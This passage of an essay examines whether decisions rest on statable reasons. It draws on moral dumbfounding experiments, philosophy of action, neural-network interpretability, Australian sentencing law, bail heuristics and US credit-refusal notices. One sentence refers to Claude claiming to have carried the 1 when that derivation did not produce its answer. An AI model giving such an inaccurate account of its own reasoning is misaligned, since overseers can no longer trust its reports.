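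There is good evidence that some of them hadn't. In the largest of three new studies, with 502 people, 125 said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. Of those, 66 had given answers that counted as a reason to condemn it under Royzman's criteria.

McHugh and colleagues therefore set someone aside only if that person had both endorsed a principle and mentioned it unprompted. For the harm principle, they also required consistency: anyone who condemned the siblings for risking harm had to condemn boxing and contact sports too. This changed the result considerably:

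| Who counts as possibly dumbfounded | Number eligible | "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Only people who endorsed neither principle | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| People who did not also state and apply a principle | 345 | 69 (20%) |

The stricter requirements have problems too. Boxers train for the risk and accept it openly, so someone can reasonably tolerate boxing and still worry about Julie and Mark. Requiring people to mention a principle unprompted also assumes that a person has a reason only if they can put it into words. Someone who had a real concern about harm but couldn't express it would count as having no reason, although whether such people have reasons is the question in dispute.

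Replications have also found moral dumbfounding, but at a lower rate than 68%. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) repeated the interviews. People admitted to having no reason in 17% of cases and fell back on declarations such as "it's just wrong" in another 9%. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) then used a computer version outside the West. The table shows how many people chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". In "Trolley", someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people.

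| Sample | Heinz | Trolley | Incest | Cannibalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (42 people) | 19% | 21% | 17% | 31% |
| India (181 people) | 11% | 26% | 18% | 24% |

In a third sample, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, less offensive stories replaced the last two. Rates of dumbfounding ranged between 9% for a broken promise to a dying mother and 19% for the trolley case. These figures fit poorly with the idea that dumbfounding requires sudden revulsion. The Indian participants were most often dumbfounded by the trolley case, which the researchers had included as one that invites reasoning.

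McHugh, Zhang and colleagues suggest that people learn to classify acts as wrong in much the same way as they learn other categories, through repetition. If nobody around them discusses why an act is wrong, they learn to judge it quickly and confidently without learning any reasons. This is especially likely with taboos. For example, in 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without discussing its arguments.

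### A principle that people follow but do not cite

Sometimes researchers can state a consideration that the people making the judgments do not mention. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, examined three principles that guided people's verdicts:

- harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by failing to act;
- harm used as a means to a goal is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect;
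- harm that involves touching the victim is worse than harm that does not.

When people justified their verdicts, they generally appealed to the first and the third, but not to the second.

The reason "He used the man's death as a means" is short, and most people would accept that it counts against pushing someone off a bridge. If it also helped produce the judgment, it passes all three tests, and the only obstacle is that the person who judged can't state it. In decision A, by contrast, nobody could have given a short answer. However, a principle can match a pattern of verdicts without having produced it. Many separate habits of judgment might together produce the same pattern, as the rough rules about squares in Othello together produce a mostly correct board.

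### Background that is never brought to mind

Several philosophers hold that people can judge for reasons they never consciously consider. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons defend a version called morphological rationalism. In this view, moral principles can be built into the standing structure of a person's mind and shape judgments without occurring as thoughts. A quick, intuitive verdict could then still rest on reasons, and someone who afterwards says "it could have hurt them" may be giving a real reason instead of inventing one.

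With Matjaž Potrč and others, Horgan has also described what such judgments are like for the person making them. *The Supervenient Causal Efficacy of Chromatically Illuminated Conscious Experience* (Henderson, Horgan and colleagues, 2022) claims that people can consciously appreciate that a lot of background information is relevant to a task, although no conscious state represents that information. It calls this chromatic illumination, because the background affects the experience like light from a hidden lamp. Getting a joke is perhaps the easiest case. A listener has to know a good deal about people and conventions to find it funny, but doesn't go through any of that knowledge before laughing.

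Potrč (2023), in *Barvna osvetlitev*, connects this with "iceberg epistemology", the view that only a small part of forming a belief is conscious. If that is right, a short list of reasons is a sample of a much larger body of considerations, and a full account would be too long to pass the test of length. Each reason on the short list could be true and favour the verdict, but refuting all of them need not undermine it.

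Background reasons are hard to tell from background causes. A childhood fright can also shape a judgment without coming to mind, but it doesn't support the judgment. If a piece of information works as a reason, changing it should at least move the verdict in the right direction. For example, if the siblings had grown up apart and would never meet again, they would have less of a relationship to damage, so someone with an unspoken concern about the relationship should object a little less. Without a result of that kind, nobody, including the speaker, can check the claim "I was responding to considerations I can't bring to mind."

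### Huckleberry Finn

Someone may also respond to a reason and sincerely deny that it is one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping someone escape slavery is a kind of theft, so he thinks he ought to turn Jim in. But when he meets men hunting for runaways, he can't do it. He lies to them and afterwards condemns himself for it.

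Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* that Huck deserves moral praise. On her account, an action earns praise if the person does it in response to the features that make it right, even if the person doesn't know that they make it right. During the journey Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in. That reason is excellent and can be stated briefly, but Huck wrongly explains his action by saying that he is weak and badly brought up.

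Whether Huck deserves praise depends largely on what he was responding to. Jonathan Bennett read the episode as a conflict between Huck's sympathy and his bad morality. If Huck felt only a pang that anyone in distress would have caused, he wasn't responding to the wrongness of slavery or to Jim's claim on him, and other critics think he deserves neither blame nor special praise. Arpaly's reading requires a more discriminating response. The novel gives some support for this, since Huck's attitude changes as he gets to know Jim, but a single episode can't settle the matter.

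If Arpaly is right, the short list of reasons a person sincerely gives for a decision can be false even though an equally short, more accurate list exists. An observer who knew Huck well might be able to give that more accurate list.

### Being able to answer "why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) suggests a much closer link between reasons and what people can say. Anscombe held that an action is intentional when a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the person answers "I wasn't aware I was doing that", but it does if the answer is "for no particular reason", just as "How much money is in your pocket?" applies to someone whose pocket is empty. So not every intentional action has a reason, but when there is one, the person can normally give it without inferring it from self-observation.

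Anscombe was writing about action. Someone who extended her idea to moral verdicts would say that the dumbfounded students judged sincerely but for no reason. What stopped Huck would be a cause of his conduct, not his reason for it. A short list of reasons would have to come from the person who decided, and a psychologist who discovered a principle behind the verdict would only be explaining the verdict.

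This view is attractive in practice because a person who can answer "why?" can also hear an objection to the answer and change course, which is a large part of what people want from reasons. But the ability to answer is an unreliable sign that someone acted for a reason. The participants who received the wrong photograph gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made, while Royzman's students had reasons and withdrew them because of how the conversation went. A defender could reply that the view concerns what people can say in good conditions, with no trick and no pressure. That reply is fair, but it makes it hard to tell whether a particular dumbfounded person had no reason or was just questioned in poor conditions.

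### Reasons that change with the context

Someone who knows every consideration behind a decision may still be unable to give each one a fixed weight. Jonathan Dancy argues, most fully in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), that a consideration can count in favour of something in one case and against it in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. Having borrowed a book from a friend is usually a reason to return it to the friend, but perhaps not if the friend stole it from a library.

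This differs from the choice between hotels, where noise had a weight of +70 regardless of the other attributes. If Dancy is right, "it would cause pain" and "I promised" have no such fixed weight.

A list of reasons can still be short on this view. Dancy separates considerations that favour an action from conditions that allow them to favour it. "I promised" favours keeping the promise. The fact that nobody forced the promise is only a condition, so an answer can omit it and still be complete. But a short list such as "I promised" reveals little about what the speaker would do in different circumstances.

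In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against ethical particularism that some pattern must connect the features of actions to their being right. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, with a fair amount of agreement. If right actions had nothing in common that a learner could pick up, no set of examples could teach anyone to do this.

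A simple calculation shows the limits of this objection. Suppose that cases differ in 20 features, each present or absent, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. If each combination had its own verdict, unrelated to the others, someone who had seen 1,000 cases would know at most about 0.1% of the verdicts and could only guess at the rest. Now suppose instead that each feature has a weight, and each pair of features has a further weight that applies when both are present. That takes 20 + 190 = 210 numbers, which a learner could plausibly pick up from examples. A feature could still count for an action in one case and against it in another, depending on which other features were present. The verdicts would then have the pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue for and much of the variation that Dancy describes, but they could not be reduced to a short list.

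### A network that sorts moral cases

Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn moral distinctions without principles. Marcello Guarini tried this in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), using examples to train a small network to sort cases into acceptable and unacceptable. Each case briefly described one person killing another or allowing another to die, with details such as the motive or the consequences. Guarini gave the network no moral rules, but it could also classify cases outside its training set.

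Guarini concluded that it may be possible to classify some moral cases without consulting principles. But he argued that principles best explain *reclassification*, in which someone notices that two verdicts don't fit together and revises one. To do that, they have to identify what the cases have in common and ask whether the difference between them matters. One of the four students in Royzman's last round of interviews did something like this when she dropped her verdict on the siblings after seeing that it conflicted with her principle about harm.

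His network is weak evidence about people, since its cases were simple and it learned only the verdicts it was given. Jackson, Pettit and Smith rightly emphasise the ability to extend verdicts to new cases, but the network does show that this ability doesn't require a rule that anyone has written down. A researcher could say the network follows a rule implicitly, but would still have to find that rule among the weights.

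### Calculating what each neuron supports

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose treating each neuron in a network as a reason that supports some propositions and counts against others, with a strength that can be calculated.

The calculation starts from a set of situations, such as 1,024 images of handwritten digits. A neuron's *reasons vector* is the list of its activations in those situations. A proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", is the set of situations in which it is true. To find out how strongly the neuron supports a proposition, the researchers give each situation a starting probability, multiply it by e^activation, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Then

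strength = ½ × ln(odds of the proposition afterwards / odds before).

An invented neuron and four equally likely images show how this works:

| Image | Shows a 3? | Thick ink? | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 2 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | no | yes | 0 |
| 4 | no | no | −1 |

The odds of a 3 start at 1 and end at (e² + e) / (1 + e⁻¹) = e², or about 7.4. The neuron therefore supports "the image shows a 3" with a strength of 1. The same steps give a strength of 0.5 for "the ink is thick". One neuron can be a reason for several propositions at once, which suits neurons with more than one function. For a group of neurons, the researchers add the vectors and repeat the calculation, which can give a single figure for the joint support of hundreds of weak contributions.

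In a real network for reading digits, Hornischer and Leitgeb found a neuron that supports "the image shows a 3" with a strength of 2.36, which multiplies the odds by about 112. This gives a precise sense in which the neuron counts in favour of "3". But the formula for support uses only the neuron's activations, not what the rest of the network does with them. If someone cut every connection leading out of the neuron, it would still support "3" just as strongly but would no longer influence any answer.

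Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore also changed activations inside the networks. In the digit network, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations the other way. For nine of the ten digits, this changed the network's answer every time. Steering it to a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the digits. In a small language model that classified film reviews, changes centred on the five positions in the residual stream that most strongly supported "positive" turned 97.9% of correct "positive" answers into "negative".

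These results show that the strengths identify where the network is sensitive. They are weaker evidence about what produced the original answers, because the interventions did much more than remove a neuron's contribution. For the film reviews, the new activation was the neuron's average minus five times its current value, so a neuron with an average of 0.5 and a current value of 2 was set to −9.5. The neuron may have had little effect on the answer at 2 even if setting it to −9.5 overturns that answer.

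The propositions in these tests were also nearly the same as the answers. "This neuron supports 3" is only an entry in a tally, as in decision A. A consideration such as "the stroke is open on the left" would be more useful, and the method could calculate support for it if somebody first labelled the images that have an open stroke. A network trained on moral cases would need labels such as "the victim consented", and the resulting reasons would be limited to what the labellers had thought of.

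### Bearing on an answer and producing it

A consideration can bear on an answer without having influenced it. Even if it did influence the answer, it may not be the reason *for which* the person gave it. The philosopher Donald Davidson describes a climber who is holding another man on a rope and realises that letting go would rid him of the weight and the danger. The thought horrifies him so much that his grip loosens. The consideration favoured letting go, at least for his own safety, and it caused him to let go, but it was not the reason for which he did so.

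The climber's case passes the three tests for a statable reason, so the tests are too generous if the aim is to find motivating reasons in the full sense. They seem to lack a requirement that the consideration have its effect *because* of what it supports. Dancy's examples suggest that researchers can check for this by changing the context so that the consideration no longer favours the answer, then seeing whether its influence disappears or reverses. If "one person killed another" moves a network towards "unacceptable" just as strongly when the killer was defending a child, the network is reacting to the killing but not to its bearing on the verdict. If the effect weakens when the context warrants it, and only then, it is reasonable to say that the network answered partly for that reason, whether or not it can report it.

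Passing such a check would not satisfy Anscombe, because the decider's own answer matters to her. It would largely satisfy Arpaly, but she would also want the decider to care about what it responds to, and no experiment on Guarini's network could show that it cares.

Researchers can test a network repeatedly on the same case with one detail changed, but a person remembers the first version and may try to be consistent. Royzman and colleagues instead compared different people, and those who believed that the siblings' relationship would survive were more likely to say that the act was OK. Verdicts across the group therefore varied with whether people expected harm, but the comparison does not show whether any particular student condemned Julie and Mark because of that expectation.

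## Criminal sentencing by overall judgment

Unlike the students who condemned Julie and Mark, a judge who sends someone to prison has to give reasons, and an appeal court may examine them. In Australia, however, those reasons need not show how the judge got from the facts to a particular number of years. The judge weighs all the relevant factors together and names one sentence, a method called *instinctive synthesis*. It is a form of *holistic judgment*, which means considering many factors together, without fixed weights or separate steps.

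The leading statements of the method come from two heroin appeals in the High Court of Australia, *Wong v The Queen* (2001) and *Markarian v The Queen* (2005). The judges disagreed about whether the method hides a judge's reasoning or is an honest account of it.

### A driver for a heroin dealer

Anthony Markarian was addicted to heroin and spent about five months driving for a dealer, Vincent Caccamo, who paid him in heroin. He pleaded guilty to knowingly taking part in the supply of 415 grams and asked the court to take four other offences into account. He had a previous conviction for supplying drugs and was on parole at the time, but by the time he was sentenced he seemed to be making real progress in giving up drugs.

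The first judge took about three and a half years as a starting point, deducted 25% for the guilty plea and imposed two and a half years. The prosecution appealed, and the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal raised the sentence to eight years. Justice Hulme, who gave that court's reasons, objected that nothing explained why the starting point was three and a half years instead of five, seven or ten. Such sentences made him wonder whether judges had plucked the figures out of the air. He set out his own reasoning in stages:

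| Stage | Running total |
|---|---|
| Maximum penalty for supplying less than 250 grams | 15 years |
| About a third off for Markarian's lesser role | 10 years |
| 25% off for the guilty plea | 7.5 years |
| 18 months to 2 years added for the other offences | 9 to 9.5 years |
| Sentence imposed | 8 years |

Hulme did not write down the later totals. Justice Michael McHugh worked them out when the case reached the High Court, but could not see why the result was eight years. Hulme had mentioned a limited reduction for Markarian's efforts to give up drugs, and had allowed for Markarian facing sentence a second time, but gave no figure for either. Although he had set out to show his working, he left 12 to 18 months of the calculation unexplained.

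### What was wrong with the arithmetic

All six High Court judges agreed that the eight-year sentence could not stand. Four of them, in a joint judgment, objected first to Hulme's starting point. A maximum penalty invites a comparison between the case at hand and the worst possible case, and Hulme never made one. He had also used the maximum for a lesser offence, rather than the 20-year maximum for Markarian's own, on the ground that supplying more than 250 grams could not deserve less than supplying that amount. The four judges called this a fallacy, because a crime involving a small quantity can be very serious, as when someone supplies heroin to make an infant an addict.

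The broader objection to arithmetic comes from *Wong*. Wong and Leung had each received 12 years for their part in importing more than nine kilograms of heroin. The Court of Criminal Appeal raised both sentences to 14 years. It also published a table of expected sentences, based on the weight of the drug, for couriers and others low in the hierarchy. For example, importing between 3.5 and 10 kilograms would normally bring 10 to 15 years.

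Three High Court judges, Gaudron, Gummow and Hayne, rejected this approach. People who help to import drugs often don't know how much they are dealing with, so weight can be a poor measure of guilt. An offender's guilty plea, remorse, help to the police and the danger this help brings are also often connected, so a judge who gives one of them its own number may distort the rest. If a judge takes off 25% for the plea and another 10% for remorse, some of the remorse may count twice.

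This resembles Dancy's view that the force of a consideration can change with context, and it has the same limits. Interactions between factors are a good reason to distrust a short list of fixed weights, but they don't show that a judge's sentences follow no pattern.

Only three of the six judges in *Wong* had endorsed instinctive synthesis in these terms. In *Markarian*, a majority accepted a milder form of it. The joint judgment sets no universal rule against sentencing in stages. Under it, judges may use arithmetic in a simple case with few factors, and they may say how much a guilty plea reduced the sentence. But they may not start from an unexplained figure and add or subtract time for each factor.

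### What the judge has to say

The four judges insisted that a judge who uses instinctive synthesis must still give reasons. Victims, the parties, appeal courts and the public need reasoning they can follow. The judgment contains no checklist, but it lists what can go wrong with a sentence, such as mistaken facts, irrelevant considerations and errors of principle. Readers can look for these errors only if the judge has stated the matters in the left-hand column.

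| The judge must state | The judge need not state |
|---|---|
| The facts found | A provisional sentence for the crime alone |
| The factors taken into account | How many months each factor added or removed |
| The purposes and principles applied, such as deterrence or reform | Why the total is eight years and not seven |

A statute can add to the left-hand column by requiring judges to specify a particular reduction.

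Judges can describe the weight of sentencing factors in words, without assigning each one a number. McHugh expected judges to indicate the factors' relative weight, for example by saying which were critical. Justice Michael Kirby thought that a judge who listed the factors without indicating how much the most important ones counted might be making an error. Judges may not always be able to describe these weights accurately, because people's reports of the weights behind their own choices vary in accuracy.

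"He was on parole" is short and supports a heavier sentence, so if it influenced the judge, it is a statable reason for one. But neither it nor anything else on the list is a reason for eight years rather than seven. Similarly, there was a reason for the first Othello network to predict a legal move, but none for it to predict C7 over the other legal moves. McHugh held that no sentence is objectively correct and that there is only a range most experienced judges would accept. If so, there may be no complete answer to "why eight?", and a judge who had to give one would be tempted to make up the missing part.

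### Invented steps and hidden ones

McHugh suspected that working in stages encourages this kind of invention. The starting figure and the size of each adjustment are themselves instinctive judgments. At the end, the judge must also ask whether the total is proportionate to the crime. If the judge then alters the components until the total looks right, McHugh regards the stages as meaningless, "if not a charade". They would then resemble Claude's claim to have carried the 1, an orderly derivation that did not produce the answer. McHugh thought Hulme might have gone from at least nine years to eight simply because the higher figure felt like too much.

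He also argues convincingly that no judge could fix a sentence for a mother who has killed her newborn baby without considering her circumstances, so such a case has no separate "crime alone" to start from. But he overstates the risk when he says that the chance of error grows exponentially with every number. If four adjustments are each 10% too high, the result is 46% too high. If the errors are independent, however, they partly cancel, and the typical error is nearer 20%.

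McHugh also cites psychological research in which people gave too much weight to one or two familiar factors. He uses it against judges who start from the crime, but it counts at least as much against weighing everything at once, because then nobody can see which factor got too much weight. He concedes that a judge using instinctive synthesis may overemphasise something without realising it.

He replies to the charge that the figures are arbitrary by pointing to the constraints judges work under. They have usually seen dozens of similar cases, they know the statistics and the appeal decisions, and they expect lawyers and the press to read what they write. These constraints make an extreme sentence less likely, but they don't show the offender which factors counted.

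Kirby agreed that there is no single correct sentence and that arithmetic cannot produce one, but he objected to judges concealing steps they had taken. If a judge took off a third for one factor, Kirby wanted the judge to say so in the reasons. This is a fairly modest demand, because it requires a figure only from a judge who used one.

He also found it ironic that Markarian won because Hulme had explained himself. If Hulme had written only that the first sentence was manifestly inadequate and that his own instinct led to eight years, the High Court would almost certainly have refused to hear the appeal.

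McHugh answered that a method deserves no credit for revealing errors that it caused. His answer covers mistakes created by the arithmetic, but not mistakes that a judge would have made anyway. Hulme's belief that supplying more than 250 grams must always be worse than supplying less could have raised the sentence just as much if he had never stated it.

### Appeals without weights

An Australian appeal court may not replace a sentence merely because it would have chosen a different one. Under *House v The King*, a 1936 High Court decision, it must find an error, which it can do in two ways.

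A *specific error* shows in the judge's reasons. The judge may have applied a wrong principle, relied on something irrelevant, mistaken the facts or overlooked something important. If the appeal court finds no such error, it can still ask whether the sentence is unreasonable or plainly unjust, which lawyers call *manifest excess* or *manifest inadequacy*. Gaudron, Gummow and Hayne explained in *Wong* that the court has to conclude that the judge must have misapplied some principle, even though the reasons don't show where or how. A marked difference from other sentences is not enough.

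The court then infers a fault from the decision itself because the stated reasons don't reveal one. Psychologists similarly inferred from shoppers' choices that position had affected them, although the shoppers denied it. Markarian's sentence gave some grounds for such an inference. In six and a half years, courts in New South Wales had sentenced 22 people for the same offence, and only two of them had received the longest term, eight years. Caccamo, who ran the business, had also received eight years, reduced from 15 because he helped the authorities.

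Kirby thought the sentence manifestly wrong, and McHugh was surprised that the Court of Criminal Appeal had not seen from these statistics that eight years was disproportionate. The four judges of the joint judgment declined to intervene over the sentence's length because the High Court knows too little about sentencing patterns in each state. The High Court sent the case back to the Court of Criminal Appeal.

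Appeal courts can detect only large errors in this way, so an improper factor with a modest effect can go unnoticed. Suppose that four to eight years is an acceptable sentence for some crime, and that a judge gives six years instead of five because of the offender's ethnicity. Six years looks unremarkable, so an appeal court would notice the bias only if the judge's reasons mentioned ethnicity. If every judge added a year for the same reason, the acceptable range would shift too, because courts base it partly on past sentences.

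### Steps, ranges and consistency

Consistency in sentencing matters because it "reflects a notion of equal justice", according to the National Judicial College of Australia's *The Jurisprudence of the High Court of Australia on Sentencing* (2023). Chief Justice Gleeson wrote in *Wong* that the outcome should depend as little as possible on which judge hears the case. The judges who rejected the table did not dispute this, but they objected that a list of expected results does not identify which differences between cases should matter.

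England and Wales rely on structured guidelines instead. A public body, the Sentencing Council, publishes them for particular offences, and courts must follow them unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. A judge typically works through these steps:

1. Place the offence in a category according to the harm and the offender's culpability.
2. Take the starting point for that category, and move up or down for aggravating and mitigating factors, normally within a set range.
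3. Consider reductions for helping the authorities and for pleading guilty.
4. If there are several offences, check that the total is proportionate.
5. Give reasons.

In drug cases the category depends on the offender's role as well as the quantity, which partly answers the objection to the table in *Wong*.

An English offender can therefore learn the category and the starting point, and can challenge either. But the guidelines do not set a number of months for each aggravating or mitigating factor, so the judge still has to weigh them together. The judge can state a reason for choosing one range over another, but perhaps not for choosing the exact sentence within it. The method explains more of the sentence than instinctive synthesis does, provided the judge follows the steps and doesn't choose the category to suit a sentence already in mind.

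The two systems are also closer than they look. After *Wong*, the Court of Criminal Appeal held in *Regina v Dale Shane Whyte* (2002) that it did not have to overrule its earlier guideline judgments, and noted that a new statute had given it additional power. Kirby pointed out that New South Wales had also introduced standard non-parole periods for some offences, which in effect require judges to start from a norm and adjust it.

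It is hard to tell from court records whether guidelines make sentences more consistent, since two sentences may differ because the crimes did. Justice Simpson, a member of the lower court in *Wong*, had opposed the table partly because past sentences for importing heroin already seemed consistent without it. Simpson was relying on a reading of the records, without a comparison group.

Two judges can also be similarly severe overall but severe in different kinds of case. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) analysed 639 files from two traffic judges in an Israeli town, who had wide discretion and were about equally severe overall. For each judge, they ranked eleven factors by how often each went with a severe punishment, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (0.07). The same driver might therefore have fared quite differently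 before the other judge, but this is only indirect evidence of inconsistency because the two judges had not sentenced the same people.

The researchers also found that combinations of factors mattered for one judge. The table shows the share of defendants whose punishment was severe, meaning in the upper half of the scale.

| | Jewish defendants | Arab defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Came to court | 45% | 46% |
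| Stayed away | 49% | 89% |

This is the sort of interaction the judges in *Wong* had in mind, since absence had no fixed weight and mattered far more for one group. But it looks more like an improper factor than a subtle judgment. There may be another explanation, such as a difference in the offences, and the 89% represents only 25 severe punishments. Both judges declined to discuss with the researchers how they made their decisions.

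### Bail and a rule with very few cues

The case for instinctive synthesis assumes that judges weigh everything together. Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested a similar assumption using bail decisions in two London courts. Magistrates make such decisions whenever they adjourn a case. They can release the defendant, with or without conditions, or order custody (Dhami, 2001, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*).

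Dhami compared two models of how the courts decided. The weighing model represented the ideal of due process, in which a court considers everything relevant. It gives each feature of a case a weight, adds the weights up and predicts a punitive decision if the total reaches a threshold. The other model, the *matching heuristic*, checks a few features in a fixed order. It predicts a punitive decision as soon as one feature points to it, without checking the rest. If none does, it predicts the lenient decision.

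The matching heuristic predicted the decisions better in both courts. The courts relied on what the police, the prosecution or the previous bench had already decided, which Dhami called "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case.

If the heuristic describes what the courts were doing, their decisions were not holistic. A refusal of bail would often have had one decisive factor and a short, true explanation, such as "the prosecution opposed bail". That explanation passes the first two tests for a statable reason, but it supports the decision only weakly, because the prosecution's view is worth following only if the prosecution had good grounds. Unlike the decider in decision A, which had 200 equal factors, the court would have a short explanation to give. But it might prefer to list all the relevant considerations instead,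 and nobody reading the list would notice anything wrong.

This seriously challenges the claim that professional judgment is holistic, at least for quick, routine decisions. It applies less to a case like Markarian's, in which judges heard detailed evidence and gave long written reasons. Those reasons show that the judges considered many factors, but not that every factor affected the sentence.

### Different processes, same decisions

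Inferring how people decide from a model that predicts their decisions is risky, partly because the comparison between the models may not have been fair. According to Leiser and Schatzberg, the psychologist Arndt Bröder objected that Dhami's heuristic could use whatever number of features worked best, while the weighing model had to use them all. This gave the heuristic an extra adjustable setting.

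Leiser and Schatzberg raised a further difficulty about which value of a feature should count as a warning sign. If 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women received severe punishments, Dhami's version of the heuristic would treat being male as the warning sign because more men were punished severely, even though the proportion was higher among women (90% against 75%).

In their traffic study, the researchers used proportions and let both models choose how many features to use. They set up the models on half of the cases, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. The two models now predicted about equally well, so Dhami's result did not recur. The heuristic still used fewer than two features on average, while the weighing model used between six and nine. Neither was very accurate. In the initial tests, the better versions of the heuristic were right about 60% of the time, compared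 with 50% for guessing. The models evidently left out much of what determined the punishments.

Even a model that predicted a judge's decisions perfectly would not show how the judge made them. Suppose a heuristic checks three features and predicts a severe punishment if any of them is present. A weighing model that gives each feature a weight of 1, with a threshold of 1, makes the same prediction in every case. One judge might stop reading at the first warning sign while another reads the whole file and adds everything up, and no record of their decisions could distinguish them. The arithmetic studies faced a similar choice between dials and separate heuristics, but those researchers could examine the network's parts and alter them.

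A court may also agree with the prosecution without deferring to it, if both are responding to something that no researcher recorded, such as a detail in the file or the defendant's manner. Dhami's finding that the earlier decisions were unrelated to the recorded characteristics makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An experiment could separate these possibilities better than court records can. Researchers could give magistrates the same file with and without a prosecution objection to bail, and vary the strength of the evidence behind the objection. Magistrates who refused bail whenever the prosecution objected, however weak the evidence, would be leaving the decision to the prosecution. If the objection mattered only when there was good evidence for it, they would be treating it as one consideration among others.

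## Credit refusals and the list of principal reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to pick out the reasons that counted most, whereas an Australian judge has to state the factors behind a sentence but not how much each one counted. The lender's duty dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age. It is easy to meet when one or two facts decided the outcome, but harder when the lender uses a score that combines many facts.

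### What the notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender's statement to be "specific" and to indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the refusal. Another sentence of the rule, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, makes it insufficient to state that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so a tally such as "112 to 88" would also be insufficient on its own.

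The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. The main points in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* are these:

- The regulation sets no number of reasons, but disclosing more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant".
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender "actually considered or scored".
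- A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without "too short".
- If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

These rules cover the first two tests for a statable reason, since the reasons given must have affected the decision and the list should be short. They are looser about the third, which is whether a reason counts in favour of the decision. A lender whose score used the age of the applicant's car must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what that has to do with repaying a loan. The car's age counts in favour of refusal only if it helps to predict who will repay, but the notice need not include any evidence that it does.

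In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when a complex algorithm made the decision. It withdrew this circular on May 12, 2025, along with a later one about the proper use of its sample forms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the agency described the withdrawal as not necessarily final (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*). In April 2026 the CFPB also changed how Regulation B treats discrimination, but it did not change the section on notices. None of this affected the statute's requirements or the commentary on notices (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A lender that uses machine learning still has to give specific and accurate reasons.

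### From a score to four reasons

The commentary suggests two ways to find the principal reasons in a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then names the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

Suppose that a score has six factors and that the averages below come from people who only just passed.

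| Factor | Applicant | Average | Short of average by | Maximum | Short of maximum by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 35 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 25 | 31 | 6 | 33 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 34 | 4 | 36 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 3 | 50 | 38 |
| Total | 112 | 148 | 36 | 239 | 127 |

Comparing the applicant's points with the average gives factors 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the top four reasons. Comparing the same points with the maximum moves factor 6 from last place to first, followed by 2 and 4 (tied) and then 1, and factor 3 drops out.

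The average is a better starting point than the maximum for explaining a refusal. People who passed averaged only 15 of the 50 points available on factor 6, so a low score there barely distinguishes this applicant from them. The commentary does not mention the maximum, and a lender who used it would have to argue that a list with a different first reason is still "substantially similar". But an applicant who wants to know where the most points are available would prefer the second list, if factor 6 is something a person can change.

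The first list covers 29 of the 36 missing points, or 81%, so it is a fair summary, but it can still mislead. If the pass mark is 145, an applicant who reached the average on all four listed factors would score 141, and the lender would refuse again.

With 200 equal shortfalls, four reasons cover only 2% of the missing points, and no choice of four is better than another, as in decision A in the first section. The rule against leaving out a principal reason does not help, because either all 200 are principal reasons or none is. The problem doesn't require exact equality. If four of the 200 shortfalls were five times as large as each of the others, they would still make up only about 9% of the total.

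### Sharing out a joint effect

In the six-factor score, each factor's points are simply added. A machine learning model may instead count a factor differently depending on the others, and then a shortfall on one factor has no fixed size. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to deal with this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Their method, Baseline Shapley, starts from the profile of an approved applicant, called the reference. It switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the refused applicant's values and records how the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order. With *m* factors there are *m*! orders, and

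share of factor *j* = average over all *m*! orders of (score just after *j* switches − score just before).

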